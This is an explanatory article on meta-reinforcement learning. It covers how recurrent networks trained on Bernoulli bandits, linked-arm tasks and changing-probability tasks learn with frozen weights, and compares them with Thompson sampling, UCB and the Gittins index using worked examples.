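# Recurrent networks that learn to learn on bandits and Harlow's object-choice task

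## Bandits, hidden parameters and learning with frozen weights

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by reward. The system acts and receives a number that scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. This usually produces a policy for one task, which is a rule that turns what the system observes into probabilities over its possible actions. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) aims to produce a system that can itself learn. Researchers train it on many related problems, each with some key fact hidden, until it can work out a new problem of the same family in a few attempts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which slow training on large amounts of data lets the system learn quickly afterwards, but may make the system less general because training fits the fast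 learning to the problems it met.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, introduced the version with recurrent networks. Each group trained a network by reinforcement learning on many small problems, then froze its weights and found that it still improved with experience on new problems.

### Bandits and regret

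The simplest of these problems is the bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example of a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms, whose payout rates the gambler doesn't know. In a Bernoulli bandit, arm $k$ pays 1 with probability $\theta_k$ and otherwise pays 0. A trial is one choice and its outcome, and an episode is a run of trials on the same bandit. The gambler can exploit the arm that has paid best so far or explore another that may be better.

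Regret measures how well a policy handles that choice. If $\mu^*$ is the mean payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ the mean payout of the arm chosen on trial $t$, then the regret over $T$ trials is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

Suppose the two arms give a reward with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so choosing at random for 100 trials gives an average regret of 25, while a policy that pulls the worse arm five times and then settles on the better one has a regret of 2.5. The formula uses the arms' means rather than the rewards received, so a pull of the worse arm counts as a mistake even when it is rewarded. This makes comparisons between policies much less noisy. A policy that starts without knowing which arm is better can't average zero regret, because its first pull is a guess that adds 0.25 on average. Experimenters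 therefore compare policies by their regret averaged over many bandits, and a good policy's cumulative regret rises early and then flattens.

### Hidden parameters and visible ones

In a simple two-armed bandit task, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and a coin flip before each episode decides which is which. The position of the good arm is a hidden parameter because it varies between episodes and the agent never observes it. A policy that ignores the past earns an average of 0.5 per trial, whichever arm it favours. A policy that repeats its last choice if it was rewarded, and switches otherwise, earns an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on the second trial. Policies that remember more trials do even better on later ones.

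If a lamp lights up above the good arm, a policy that maps the lamp to an arm earns 0.9 from the first trial without any memory. The agent can learn that mapping during training, which leaves nothing to learn within an episode. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark for both multi-task and meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), makes the same distinction. In multi-task RL, the policy is $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, where $s$ is the current state and $z$ encodes the task. In meta-RL, the policy does not receive $z$ and has to adapt to the task by acting in it.

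The same distinction caused a practical problem in supervised learning, where a network trains on correct answers instead of rewards. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) gives the example of a system that should use a patient's medical history to make predictions from their symptoms. If the input also identifies the patient, the system can memorise the training patients and ignore their histories. It then does well on new data from those patients but fails on new patients. The solution is to construct tasks that conflict. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) calls tasks mutually exclusive when no single model can solve them all at once, so the system has to use the data from each task to solve it.

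A hidden parameter forces an agent to learn only if different problems require different strategies, as Duan and colleagues state. If the left arm were the better one in every training bandit, "always left" would be the best policy even if the arm's exact payout rate were hidden and varied. When the best strategy does vary, the agent has to act on its estimate of which problem it is in, and its only evidence is its own past choices and rewards. Beck and colleagues describe this as a partially observable problem. The identity of the problem is a part of the state that the agent cannot see, so the best policy in general depends on the whole history of observations, actions and rewards.

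### The network and its training

A network with no memory cannot implement a policy that depends on history. A recurrent network can, because its activations on one step feed into the next. Most experiments in this line use the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network built to hold information for a long time. It carries a cell state $c_t$ from step to step:

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t).$$

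Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is candidate new content and $h_t$ is the output. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input and its previous output, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the cell state passes through almost unchanged. The network can therefore easily keep what it has stored, but it has to learn when to overwrite it and what to read out.

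Wang and colleagues used the following procedure, with small variations, in all their experiments.

1. A program draws a problem from the training distribution, for instance by picking a payout probability for each arm, and resets the LSTM's activations.
2. On each step the LSTM receives its last action and the reward that followed. It also receives an observation if the task has one, such as an image. In the bandit experiments it receives the trial number too.
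3. The LSTM outputs a probability for each action, from which the program samples the next choice, and an estimate of the reward still to come.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called advantage actor-critic adjusts the weights. Then a new episode begins with a new problem.
5. After many thousands of episodes the experimenters freeze the weights and run the network on newly drawn problems, still resetting the activations at the start of each.

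The actor-critic step deserves a closer look, because it explains how exploration can arise when nobody has programmed it. Let $R_t$ be the discounted reward from trial $t$ onward (later rewards count for somewhat less) and $V_t$ the network's own estimate of it. The algorithm changes the weights in the direction

$$(R_t - V_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the network's weights. An action becomes more probable if what followed it was better than the estimate, and less probable if it was worse. A second term improves the estimate, and a third rewards the network for keeping its choices varied, so that it does not settle too early in training. What matters is that $R_t$ reaches beyond the current trial. A pull of an untested arm may pay nothing and still lead to twenty good choices, and those twenty rewards count in its favour. The algorithm passes the correction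 back through the earlier time steps, so it can also reshape what the LSTM stored along the way.

The outer algorithm, actor-critic, changes the network's weights slowly over thousands of problems, while the learned algorithm is whatever the trained network does in its activations to get better within one problem. Freezing the weights switches off the outer algorithm, so any improvement during a test episode has to come from the activations, as Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) argue in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. The reset at the start of each episode stops the network from carrying the answer to one bandit into the next. As a control, Wang and colleagues withheld the reward input and left everything else alone, and their networks chose at chance level.

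Duan and colleagues built nearly the same system, but with a gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM) as the network and trust region policy optimization as the outer algorithm. Both designs worked, which suggests that the effect does not depend on one choice of network or optimiser. The terminology also differs, which confuses people. In *RL²*, a "trial" is a whole series of episodes on one problem, and the network's activations carry over between episodes within a trial.

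### What an ideal learner would keep in mind

A full history is an unwieldy thing to base a decision on, and an ideal reasoner does not need all of it. The belief state is the set of probabilities that such a reasoner assigns to the hidden parameters after the choices and rewards so far. For a bandit with hidden parameters $w$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid \text{history}) \propto p(w)\prod_t P(r_t \mid a_t, w),$$

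where $p(w)$ is the prior, the distribution from which the problems come. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, show that the belief state, together with whatever the agent currently observes, is enough for choosing the best action.

The calculations are easy for Bernoulli arms. Assume that each arm's payout rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other arm's. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1, 1). In the update rule given by Russo and colleagues, a win adds 1 to the first parameter of the arm pulled, a loss adds 1 to the second, and the other arm's parameters stay the same. The expected payout of an arm at Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

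| Trial | Result | Belief about A | Expected payout of A | Belief about B | Expected payout of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 1 | A pays | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 2 | A does not pay | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| 3 | A pays | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |

The order of A's wins and losses has dropped out. Four counts hold everything the history says about the two arms.

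They do not determine which arm to pull fourth, though. A has the higher expected payout, but B is untried, and the chance that B is really the better arm is 0.4. If only one trial remains, the agent cannot use anything it learns about B, so A is the right choice, 0.60 against 0.50. With two trials left, pulling A and then choosing well earns 1.20 on average. Pulling B first earns 0.50 on average. Half the time B pays, its estimate rises to 0.67 and the agent pulls it again; otherwise the agent goes back to A at 0.60. The total is about 1.13. A is still better, but the gap falls from 0.10 with one trial left to 0.067 with two, 0.050 with three and 0.033 with four. In a long enough episode the order reverses, because the agent can use a good discovery about B on many later pulls.

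A policy that does this calculation for every belief state and every number of remaining trials is Bayes-optimal, meaning it earns the most reward on average over the given distribution of problems. The optimal policy depends on that distribution, which serves as the prior, so a network trained on one family of bandits may have learned a policy that is close to ideal for that family but poor for another.

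The calculation also grows quickly. Two Bernoulli arms and 100 trials produce about 4.4 million belief states in which the agent might have to choose, which a computer can handle, but ten arms produce more than $10^{22}$. Some meta-RL systems therefore contain a separate part that approximates the belief state, a design that *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes as task inference. Humplik and colleagues trained such a part using information about the true task. The plain LSTM has neither the separate part nor this information. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that it should still end up tracking something equivalent to the belief state, because training hides which problem generated the data and the network can score well only by extracting from the past whatever predicts the future. This argument assumes that training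 comes close to the best achievable solution, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Thompson sampling, UCB and the Gittins index

Experimenters mostly compare the trained networks with hand-designed bandit algorithms. The crudest of these, the greedy rule, always pulls the arm with the highest current estimate, and it can get stuck on a bad arm. In an example from Russo and colleagues, three arms give rewards with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy rule happens to try the worst arm first and gets two rewards. It never switches, because that arm's estimate never drops to 0.5, the estimate for each of the other two.

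Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one plausible payout rate for each arm from the current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the worked example it would pull B with probability 0.4, which is the probability that B is the better arm. This directs exploration sensibly, since it almost never pulls an arm that is almost certainly bad. But it doesn't account for how many trials remain, so it would still pull B with probability 0.4 on the last trial, when the information has no further use. Ortega and colleagues therefore distinguish Thompson samplers from Bayes-optimal agents.

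UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. In the form that Duan and colleagues used, it pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the arm's estimated mean, $T_i$ is how often the agent has pulled it, and $c$ is a constant that the experimenter tunes. Neglected arms gain a growing bonus and eventually get another try. The standard form of UCB needs no prior, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. That guarantee is about long runs. Over 100 trials or fewer there is room to do better, particularly for a method that knows the prior and the length of the episode.

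The Gittins index is the most demanding of the three. It gives each arm a number computed only from the beliefs about that arm, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest number. Computing the numbers separately avoids the explosion of belief states. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, interprets the index as the highest price per round that a rational learner would pay for the right to play the arm and stop at any time. Gittins proved in 1979 that the rule is Bayes-optimal, provided that the arms are independent, the run is infinite, and the value of future reward shrinks by a constant factor per step.

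The experiments don't meet the second condition, and some don't meet the first. Wang and colleagues wrongly describe the index as Bayes-optimal in the finite case, while Duan and colleagues state the condition correctly. Lattimore gives a counterexample with only two trials and normally distributed rewards. One arm has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the other has variance 1/2 and an adjustable prior mean. The index rule starts with the second arm when that arm's prior mean exceeds about 0.082, but the optimal policy does so only above about 0.116, so the index rule makes the wrong first choice between those values.

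In practice the error is small. Lattimore found the index rule and the exact Bayesian policy almost indistinguishable for two arms and short runs. The Gittins curve is therefore an approximate ceiling for independent arms in a fixed-length test. A network that comes near it is doing about as well as possible, and a network can score slightly above it because the index rule is not exactly optimal in this setting. When the arms are linked, so that pulling one also gives information about the other, the index leaves that information out, and a network that uses it can do much better.

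## Two-armed bandits with independent and linked arms

This line of work starts with the bandit experiments that Wang and colleagues ran in 2016. Their networks had only 48 LSTM units, and the problems were so simple that good hand-designed algorithms already existed for most of them. This simplicity is useful because the learned algorithm can be compared with the hand-designed ones, and for several tasks a reader can work out the best possible play by hand. Wang and colleagues summarised the results again in 2018, with a few additions, in their paper on the prefrontal cortex.

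### Independent arms

For the first task, Wang and colleagues drew each arm's payout probability independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Training ran for 20,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The bonus for varied choices started large and shrank to zero, so by the end it no longer discouraged a network from settling on one arm. They then froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes.

With arms drawn this way, the better arm yields an average reward of 2/3, and a random pull yields 1/2. Random choice therefore has an average regret of 1/6 per trial, or about 16.7 per episode. The trained network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index.

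Beating Thompson sampling over 100 trials is easier than it sounds. In a comparison by Duan and colleagues from the same year, with five arms and 100 pulls, Thompson sampling earned 74.7 on average and the greedy rule earned 74.8. With 50 arms, Thompson sampling earned only 64.5 against the greedy rule's 78.0, because 100 pulls are too few for that much exploration to be worthwhile. Unlike Thompson sampling and UCB, Wang's network could also learn to stop exploring in time, because it had trained only on episodes of exactly 100 trials.

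Networks without the reward input stayed at chance both here and on the linked arms described below, even in the easiest version. Their remaining inputs, the last action and the trial number, carry no information about which arm is better, so training can produce nothing better than a fixed pattern of pulls. This control shows that the networks given rewards did not find the better arm by some other route, such as a flaw in how the program generated the problems, but it does not show what they compute from the rewards.

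All the published curves average the best 5 of 100 training runs, each with its own randomly drawn learning rate and discount factor (the number that sets how much less a later reward counts). Wang and colleagues picked the best five on half of the 300 test episodes and plotted their regret on the other half. This is the right way to select, because luck on the first 150 episodes doesn't improve the plotted results. But since the curves leave out the other 95 runs, they show only that this method can produce a player better than Thompson sampling and UCB if someone trains a hundred networks and keeps the best few, not how well a typical run performs.

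Plotting only the best run can make a method look much better than it usually is. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) trained the same kind of learner five times on a different bandit and plotted every run. Four of the runs earned exactly 50 over 100 pulls. The average of all five was 56.1, so the fifth must have earned about 80.

In two example episodes from Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper, the network tries both arms and then settles on the better one, sooner when the reward probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75 than when they are 0.6 and 0.4. Regret curves can't establish whether the network reaches that choice by the same steps as an ideal player, so *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compared LSTM bandit players with the exact solution.

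### Linked arms

In the next four tasks, the two payout probabilities add up to one, so $p_1 = 1 - p_2$. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy task, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium task, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard task. In these three tasks, a coin flip decides which arm gets the higher probability. In the uniform task, $p_1$ can be anything between 0 and 1.

A player may know how the medium task works but not which arm is the good one. A win on the left arm is three times as likely if left is the good arm (0.75 against 0.25), so it multiplies the odds in favour of left by 3. A loss on the left arm divides them by 3. Because the arms are linked, the right arm is just as informative. A loss on the right is also three times as likely if left is the good arm, so it multiplies the odds in favour of left by 3.

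The player can therefore keep a single running count. Each outcome that favours left (left pays, or right fails to pay) adds 1, and each outcome that favours right subtracts 1. At a count of $n$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{left is better})}{P(\text{right is better})} = 3^{\,n}.$$

Three net outcomes in favour of left give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. In the hard task the factor is only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the player needs about eight net outcomes for similar odds, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. Because 40% of outcomes point to the wrong arm, the net count in favour of the better arm grows by only 0.2 per trial on average, and reaching eight takes 40 trials.

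| Task | Payouts | Factor per outcome | Net outcomes for odds of 25 to 1 or better | Average trials to get there | Regret of random play over 100 trials | Regret of ideal play over 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 / 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.75 / 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.5 | 8 | 40 | 10 | 2.3 |

A player who treats linked arms as independent learns much less from the same evidence. After three straight wins on the left arm, this player estimates the chance of winning at 0.8 for left and still 0.5 for right, and puts the probability that left is better at 0.8 instead of 0.96. The player will keep testing the right arm, which wastes pulls because, with linked arms, the wins on left are already strong evidence that right is worse.

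The linked tasks test whether training on linked bandits produces an algorithm that uses the link, without the network being told that there is one. They do not test exploration, because pulling either arm is equally informative. The player never has to give up reward to learn, so the ideal policy is to pull the arm that the count favours. Wang and colleagues likewise note that their networks could do well on these tasks while always choosing the arm that seemed best.

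### Training on one distribution and testing on another

Wang and colleagues trained networks on each of the five distributions, four linked and one independent, and then tested them across distributions.

When tested on linked arms, networks trained on linked arms did better than those trained on independent arms in every version of the task. They also did about as well as the Gittins index, though this is less impressive than it would be on independent arms, because the index ignores the link. In a cleaner comparison in the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of network on the same pair of arms, with reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The network trained on linked arms identified the better arm faster. Since the test problem was identical, the difference must come from the weights learned in training.

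The same specialisation made networks trained on any of the linked distributions worse on independent arms. This can happen, for example, when the arms pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. If a player who relies on the link starts with the 0.8 arm, each payout counts as evidence that the other arm is bad. The evidence usually builds up in favour of the 0.8 arm, and the player never finds out that the other arm is better. If the first pull is random, a player who always chooses the arm that the evidence favours gets stuck on the worse arm for good about 41% of the time. That player's expected regret over 100 trials is about 4, hardly better than the 5 expected from random choice.

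Two poor arms cause the opposite problem. If they give rewards with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, most pulls fail, and the player treats each failure as evidence for the other arm. The player keeps switching for the whole episode and spends about 43% of the pulls on the worse arm. Pairs of good or poor arms are common, because two independently drawn probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5 half of the time.

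Among the linked distributions, networks trained on the easy or medium task did well on the uniform version, which covers a much wider range of payouts. They also matched or slightly beat networks trained on the hard task when tested on that task. Networks trained on the hard task did rather poorly on the other three.

Wang and colleagues present the first half of this result as evidence of some generalisation beyond the training distribution, but it need not show generalisation to new kinds of problem, because the ideal policy is the same in all four linked distributions. Each outcome changes the odds by a factor of 9 in the easy task and 1.5 in the hard one, but a player only needs to know which arm the count favours, and that doesn't depend on the factor. In the uniform version the odds follow a different formula, but the count still identifies the favoured arm. So a network that has learned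 to count accurately on one of these tasks should do well on all of them.

Good transfer to the hard task does rule out some cruder policies, such as repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that wasn't. This policy picks the wrong arm only 10% of the time in the easy task but 40% of the time in the hard task, where its regret is about 8, compared with 2.3 for ideal play and 10 for random play. A network trained on the easy task could have used something like this with some loss of reward, but it would then have done poorly on the hard task.

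Networks trained only on the hard task transfer poorly to the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training leaves the learned algorithm more constrained by prior knowledge, perhaps because the original problem was difficult to solve. The difficulty probably explains more of the poor transfer, since the right prior knowledge for the hard task would not hurt performance on the others. In the easy task, ideal play earns about 39 more per episode than random play, and chance typically moves the total by only about 3. In the hard task, ideal play earns less than 8 more, and chance moves the total by about 5. The outer algorithm must use these totals to identify which weight changes were improvements, and in the hard task most of what it receives is noise.

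Later work with much larger networks fits this explanation. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on bandits by reinforcement learning. In one condition, they replaced the random rewards in the training signal with a score computed from the arms' true means, so that pulling the better arm scored well even when it gave no reward. The models still saw only the random rewards when choosing. This change made training more efficient on bandits with very noisy rewards.

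The selection of runs may also inflate the transfer results. Wang and colleagues chose the top five runs "for each agent-task configuration", an ambiguous phrase that could mean a separate choice for every pairing of training and test distribution. If so, the transfer results come from the networks that happened to transfer best, and a network chosen only for its score on its own training task might do worse.

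### Eleven arms, one of them informative

Unlike the tasks so far, the 11-armed task requires a player to choose an arm that is known to be worse. One of the first ten arms, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identifies the target: 0.1 means arm 1, 0.2 means arm 2, and so on. The payouts are fixed within each five-trial episode, and the target changes at random between episodes.

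On the first trial a candidate pays 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 on average, and the eleventh arm pays only 0.55. A player who buys the information anyway can pull the target on the remaining four trials, for an average total of

$$0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55.$$

The alternative is to try the candidates in random order without repeats and stay on the target once it turns up. By trial $t$ such a player has found the target with probability $t/10$, so the average payout on that trial is $1 + 4t/10$. Over five trials this gives

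$$1.4 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.6 + 3.0 = 11.0.$$

The cost of the information comes back immediately. Even with only two trials, buying first earns 5.55 and searching earns 3.2.

The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and the target from then on. Thompson sampling searched among the candidates, even when Wang and colleagues gave it the true prior, because it only pulls arms that might be the best, and the eleventh arm never is. UCB did even worse. It starts by trying every arm once, so with eleven arms and five trials, it keeps trying new arms to the end, even after it has found the target.

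Here the network gives up immediate reward for information, which neither of these standard algorithms manages to do. But the eleventh arm is the informative one in every episode, so the network's weights can store the decision to pull it first. Within an episode, the network only has to learn which arm the payout identifies as the target. Wang and colleagues also gave the network a separate input for each possible reward value, which made the payout much easier to read. The result therefore shows that training can find a useful first move that sacrifices immediate reward. It doesn't show whether the network could work out which arm is informative if someone relabelled the arms.

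During training, the task also rewards a network for pulling the eleventh arm before it can use the information well. Suppose a half-trained network pulls that arm first, then picks the target with probability $q$ on each of the four remaining trials, earning 5 for the target and 1 otherwise. It earns $0.55 + 4(1 + 4q)$ on average, while a network that picks candidates blindly on all five trials earns 7.0. Pulling the eleventh arm therefore earns more once $q$ is above about 0.15, which is only slightly better than the 0.10 probability of finding the target with a blind guess. If the network has meanwhile learned to search without repeats, $q$ must exceed about 0.40.

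Norman and Clune designed their bandit so that exploration earns no reward early in training. Its first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms pay 0 on average across bandits, but the best of them usually pays far more than 0.5. The four runs that earned exactly 50 had learned to pull only the safe arm, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3 on the same problems. Norman and Clune argue that a network at the start of training can't reliably return to a good arm after finding one, so each pull of an unknown arm loses reward, and the outer algorithm trains exploration away before it can become useful. When they lowered the safe arm's payout to 0, the same method explored and did well, although every problem now offered less reward.

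So gathering information has to gain more reward than it loses even for the unskilled network early in training, not just for an ideal player. Wang's 11-armed task meets that condition, but the bandit with the safe arm does not.

### More arms and longer runs

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in structure that a network could exploit, while Duan and colleagues kept the arms independent and made the problems bigger, with 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Their network had 256 gated recurrent units and trained for up to 1,000 updates on batches of 250,000. They gave the Bayesian methods the true prior and tuned the constants of the hand-designed algorithms separately for each setting, so the comparison does not favour the network. The last column of the table below gives the network's gain over random choice as a share of the Gittins index's gain. The row for 1,000 pulls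 comes from *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), which repeated and extended the comparison.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Gittins index | Recurrent network | Share of Gittins gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 101% |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 99% |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 97% |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 88% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 499.8 | 944.1 | 847.4 | 78% |

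The network matches the Gittins index on runs of up to 100 pulls but falls behind as the runs get longer, especially when there are many arms. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning to imitate the index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. A network of this size can therefore implement a good enough algorithm for 50 arms and 500 pulls, but the reinforcement learning procedure failed to find it.

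The discount factor may be part of the reason. Duan and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99 per pull but scored the undiscounted total of rewards. A reward 300 pulls away therefore counts for 5% of its value in training, which gives little credit to an early search through 50 arms that improves rewards over the rest of a long run. Imitation avoids this problem because every choice has a correct answer.

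At 1,000 pulls, architecture also begins to matter. The network in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* uses attention to look up earlier steps directly instead of carrying everything forward in its activations. With the same outer algorithm, it earned 889.8, or 88% of the Gittins gain, which closes a little under half of the gap between the recurrent network and the Gittins index.

Nine years later the outer algorithm was still a weak point. Chen and colleagues trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with 50 trials. The prompt listed each arm's pull count and average reward, so the models did not have to remember earlier trials. After training, they performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, and their performance carried over to runs six times as long and to bandits with a different type of reward. Rewarding a model for making the same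 choice as UCB produced the most consistent results. Like Duan's imitation of the Gittins index, this method gives the model a correct answer for every pull. The models' average regret looked good, but in a minority of runs they abandoned the best arm early and never returned to it. This happened more often after training than before.

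## Bandits whose reward probabilities change

In the bandits so far, the reward probabilities stayed fixed within an episode, so an outcome from the first trial was as informative as one from the last. If the probabilities can change partway through, old outcomes become misleading, and a player has to decide how quickly to discount them. The right speed depends on how often the probabilities change, which researchers call volatility.

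### Why the learning rate should follow the volatility

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of learning in psychology, keeps an estimate $V$ of what an arm pays and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + a\,(r - V).$$

The learning rate $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The last ten outcomes make up 65% of the estimate when $a = 0.1$, and the last two make up 75% when $a = 0.5$.

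Suppose two linked arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The player keeps an estimate $V$ for the left arm, counting a loss on the right as a win on the left and a win on the right as a loss on the left, and picks left whenever $V$ is above 0.5. If $V$ is 0.8 when the arms swap probabilities, its expected value $n$ trials later is $0.2 + 0.6\,(1-a)^n$, where $a$ is the learning rate. This falls below 0.5 after seven trials with the low rate and after two with the high one.

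But at the high rate of $a = 0.5$, the latest outcome makes up half of the estimate. That is enough to decide the choice by itself, so the player chooses wrongly on 20% of trials even if the arms never swap. The table gives approximate error counts for a player whose estimate has already settled.

| Learning rate | Wrong choices per 100 trials, arms never swap | Wrong choices per 100 trials, arms swap every 25 trials |
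|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | fewer than 1 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 |

The low learning rate is far better in the stable bandit and clearly worse in the changing one. A player who doesn't know the volatility has to either infer it from the outcomes or use a compromise rate that is wrong for both bandits.

### Slow and fast episodes

In 2016 Wang and colleagues trained networks on linked arms whose probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The networks could infer the type of episode only from the rewards. The trained network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate of 0.5, the best fixed rate for this mix of episodes.

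The comparison with the fixed-rate learner is the most informative. UCB is designed for arms that don't change, so it never discards old outcomes. Thompson sampling allowed for change, but Wang and colleagues gave it a single volatility for all episodes. They also describe its model as a Gaussian random walk, which drifts gradually, but the bandit's changes as sudden jumps. If both descriptions are accurate, Thompson sampling was set up for the wrong kind of change. None of the three competitors could adjust to the type of episode, so the result doesn't show how close the network came to a player who infers the volatility as well as possible.

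To test whether the network adjusted its learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to its choices in blocks of ten episodes, each block all slow or all fast. Models with a separate learning rate for each block fit the choices better than models with the rate held at 0.5, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and the fitted rates were higher in the fast episodes. The same analysis of the fixed-rate learner's choices recovered its fixed rate, so the fitting procedure did not create the difference. Adding a parameter for random lapses also improved the fit to the network, which suggests that its algorithm isn't exactly Rescorla-Wagner.

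The network could have a higher fitted learning rate in fast episodes without estimating volatility. A Bayesian player who assumes the same chance of a swap in every episode is unsure more often in fast episodes, and new outcomes change the player's beliefs most when the player is unsure. A Rescorla-Wagner fit would probably give a higher rate there too, although the player does not distinguish between slow and fast episodes.

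### The Behrens task

In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues looked inside the network, using a task on which Behrens and colleagues (2007) had found that people learn faster when payoffs are volatile. The two arms are again linked. Each trial also shows how much each arm would pay if it paid, so the player has to weigh the amounts against the estimated probabilities. A test episode had 200 trials. In the stable half, the left arm's probability stayed at 0.25 or 0.75, and in the volatile half it alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials. Either half could come first.

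Wang and colleagues trained eight networks, identical except for their random seeds, for 40,000 episodes each. With their weights frozen, the networks showed higher fitted learning rates in the volatile blocks, as people do. More importantly, the learned algorithm responds to a swap within a single episode. Wang and colleagues stress that the fitted rates are orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's learning rate of 0.00005, but this ratio means little because the outer rate scales changes to weights, while the fitted rate scales changes to a value estimate.

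The networks had plenty of practice at adjusting, because the training program moved between two regimes:

- In the stable regime the arms never swapped, and the better one paid with probability 0.75.
- In the volatile regime the arms swapped with probability 0.2 on every trial, and the better one always paid.

The regime changed with a probability of roughly 1% to 3% per trial, so a typical episode contained several changes. A network that adjusted its learning rate at the right moments earned more reward, so the outer algorithm could reinforce this behavior. The experiment shows that training can produce an adjustable learning rate when one is useful for the training problems.

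Wang and colleagues deliberately tied the payout probabilities to the regimes. In the original statistical model from Behrens and colleagues, the two were separate, and adjusting the learning rate made less difference to reward. Wang and colleagues report similar results with that model but don't show the data. Tying the two together also gives the network an easy clue to which regime it is in. In the volatile regime every outcome is reliable, so the latest outcome alone gives the best estimate of which arm is better. In the stable regime a quarter of the outcomes are misleading, so averaging over outcomes works better.

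The test's volatile periods differed from those in training. Swaps came every 25 trials instead of every five on average, and 20% of outcomes pointed to the wrong arm instead of none. This combination was new to the networks, but both values fell between those of the two training regimes.

The network's activations give some evidence that it represents volatility. In 37% of the units, or about 18 of 48, activity varied with the true volatility after allowing for the last reward, the next action and the current reward probability. On episodes left out of the fit, a linear readout of all the units could also predict the volatility estimate of a Bayesian player who knew how the training problems were made. This makes it less likely that the higher learning rates are a by-product of uncertainty, but doesn't rule it out. A unit that responded to recent surprises would also track volatility, since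 surprises are more common when the arms' reward probabilities swap often. A stronger test would be to alter these units' activity and see whether the learning rate changes.

### Payoff ranges left out of training

Another simulation in the 2018 paper includes a deliberate test on values that the network had not met. The task comes from an experiment with monkeys, and here the reward probabilities change in response to the player's own choices. An arm becomes more likely to pay the longer the player leaves it alone. If $p_0$ is its baseline probability and $n$ the number of trials since the last choice of that arm, it pays with probability

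$$p = 1 - (1 - p_0)^{\,n+1}.$$

The two baselines always add up to 0.5. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.1. A player who keeps choosing the better arm gets a reward 40% of the time. After four trials without being chosen, the poorer arm gives a reward with probability $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$, so it is now the better choice. A good approximate strategy is to choose each arm in proportion to the rewards it yields, which psychologists call matching.

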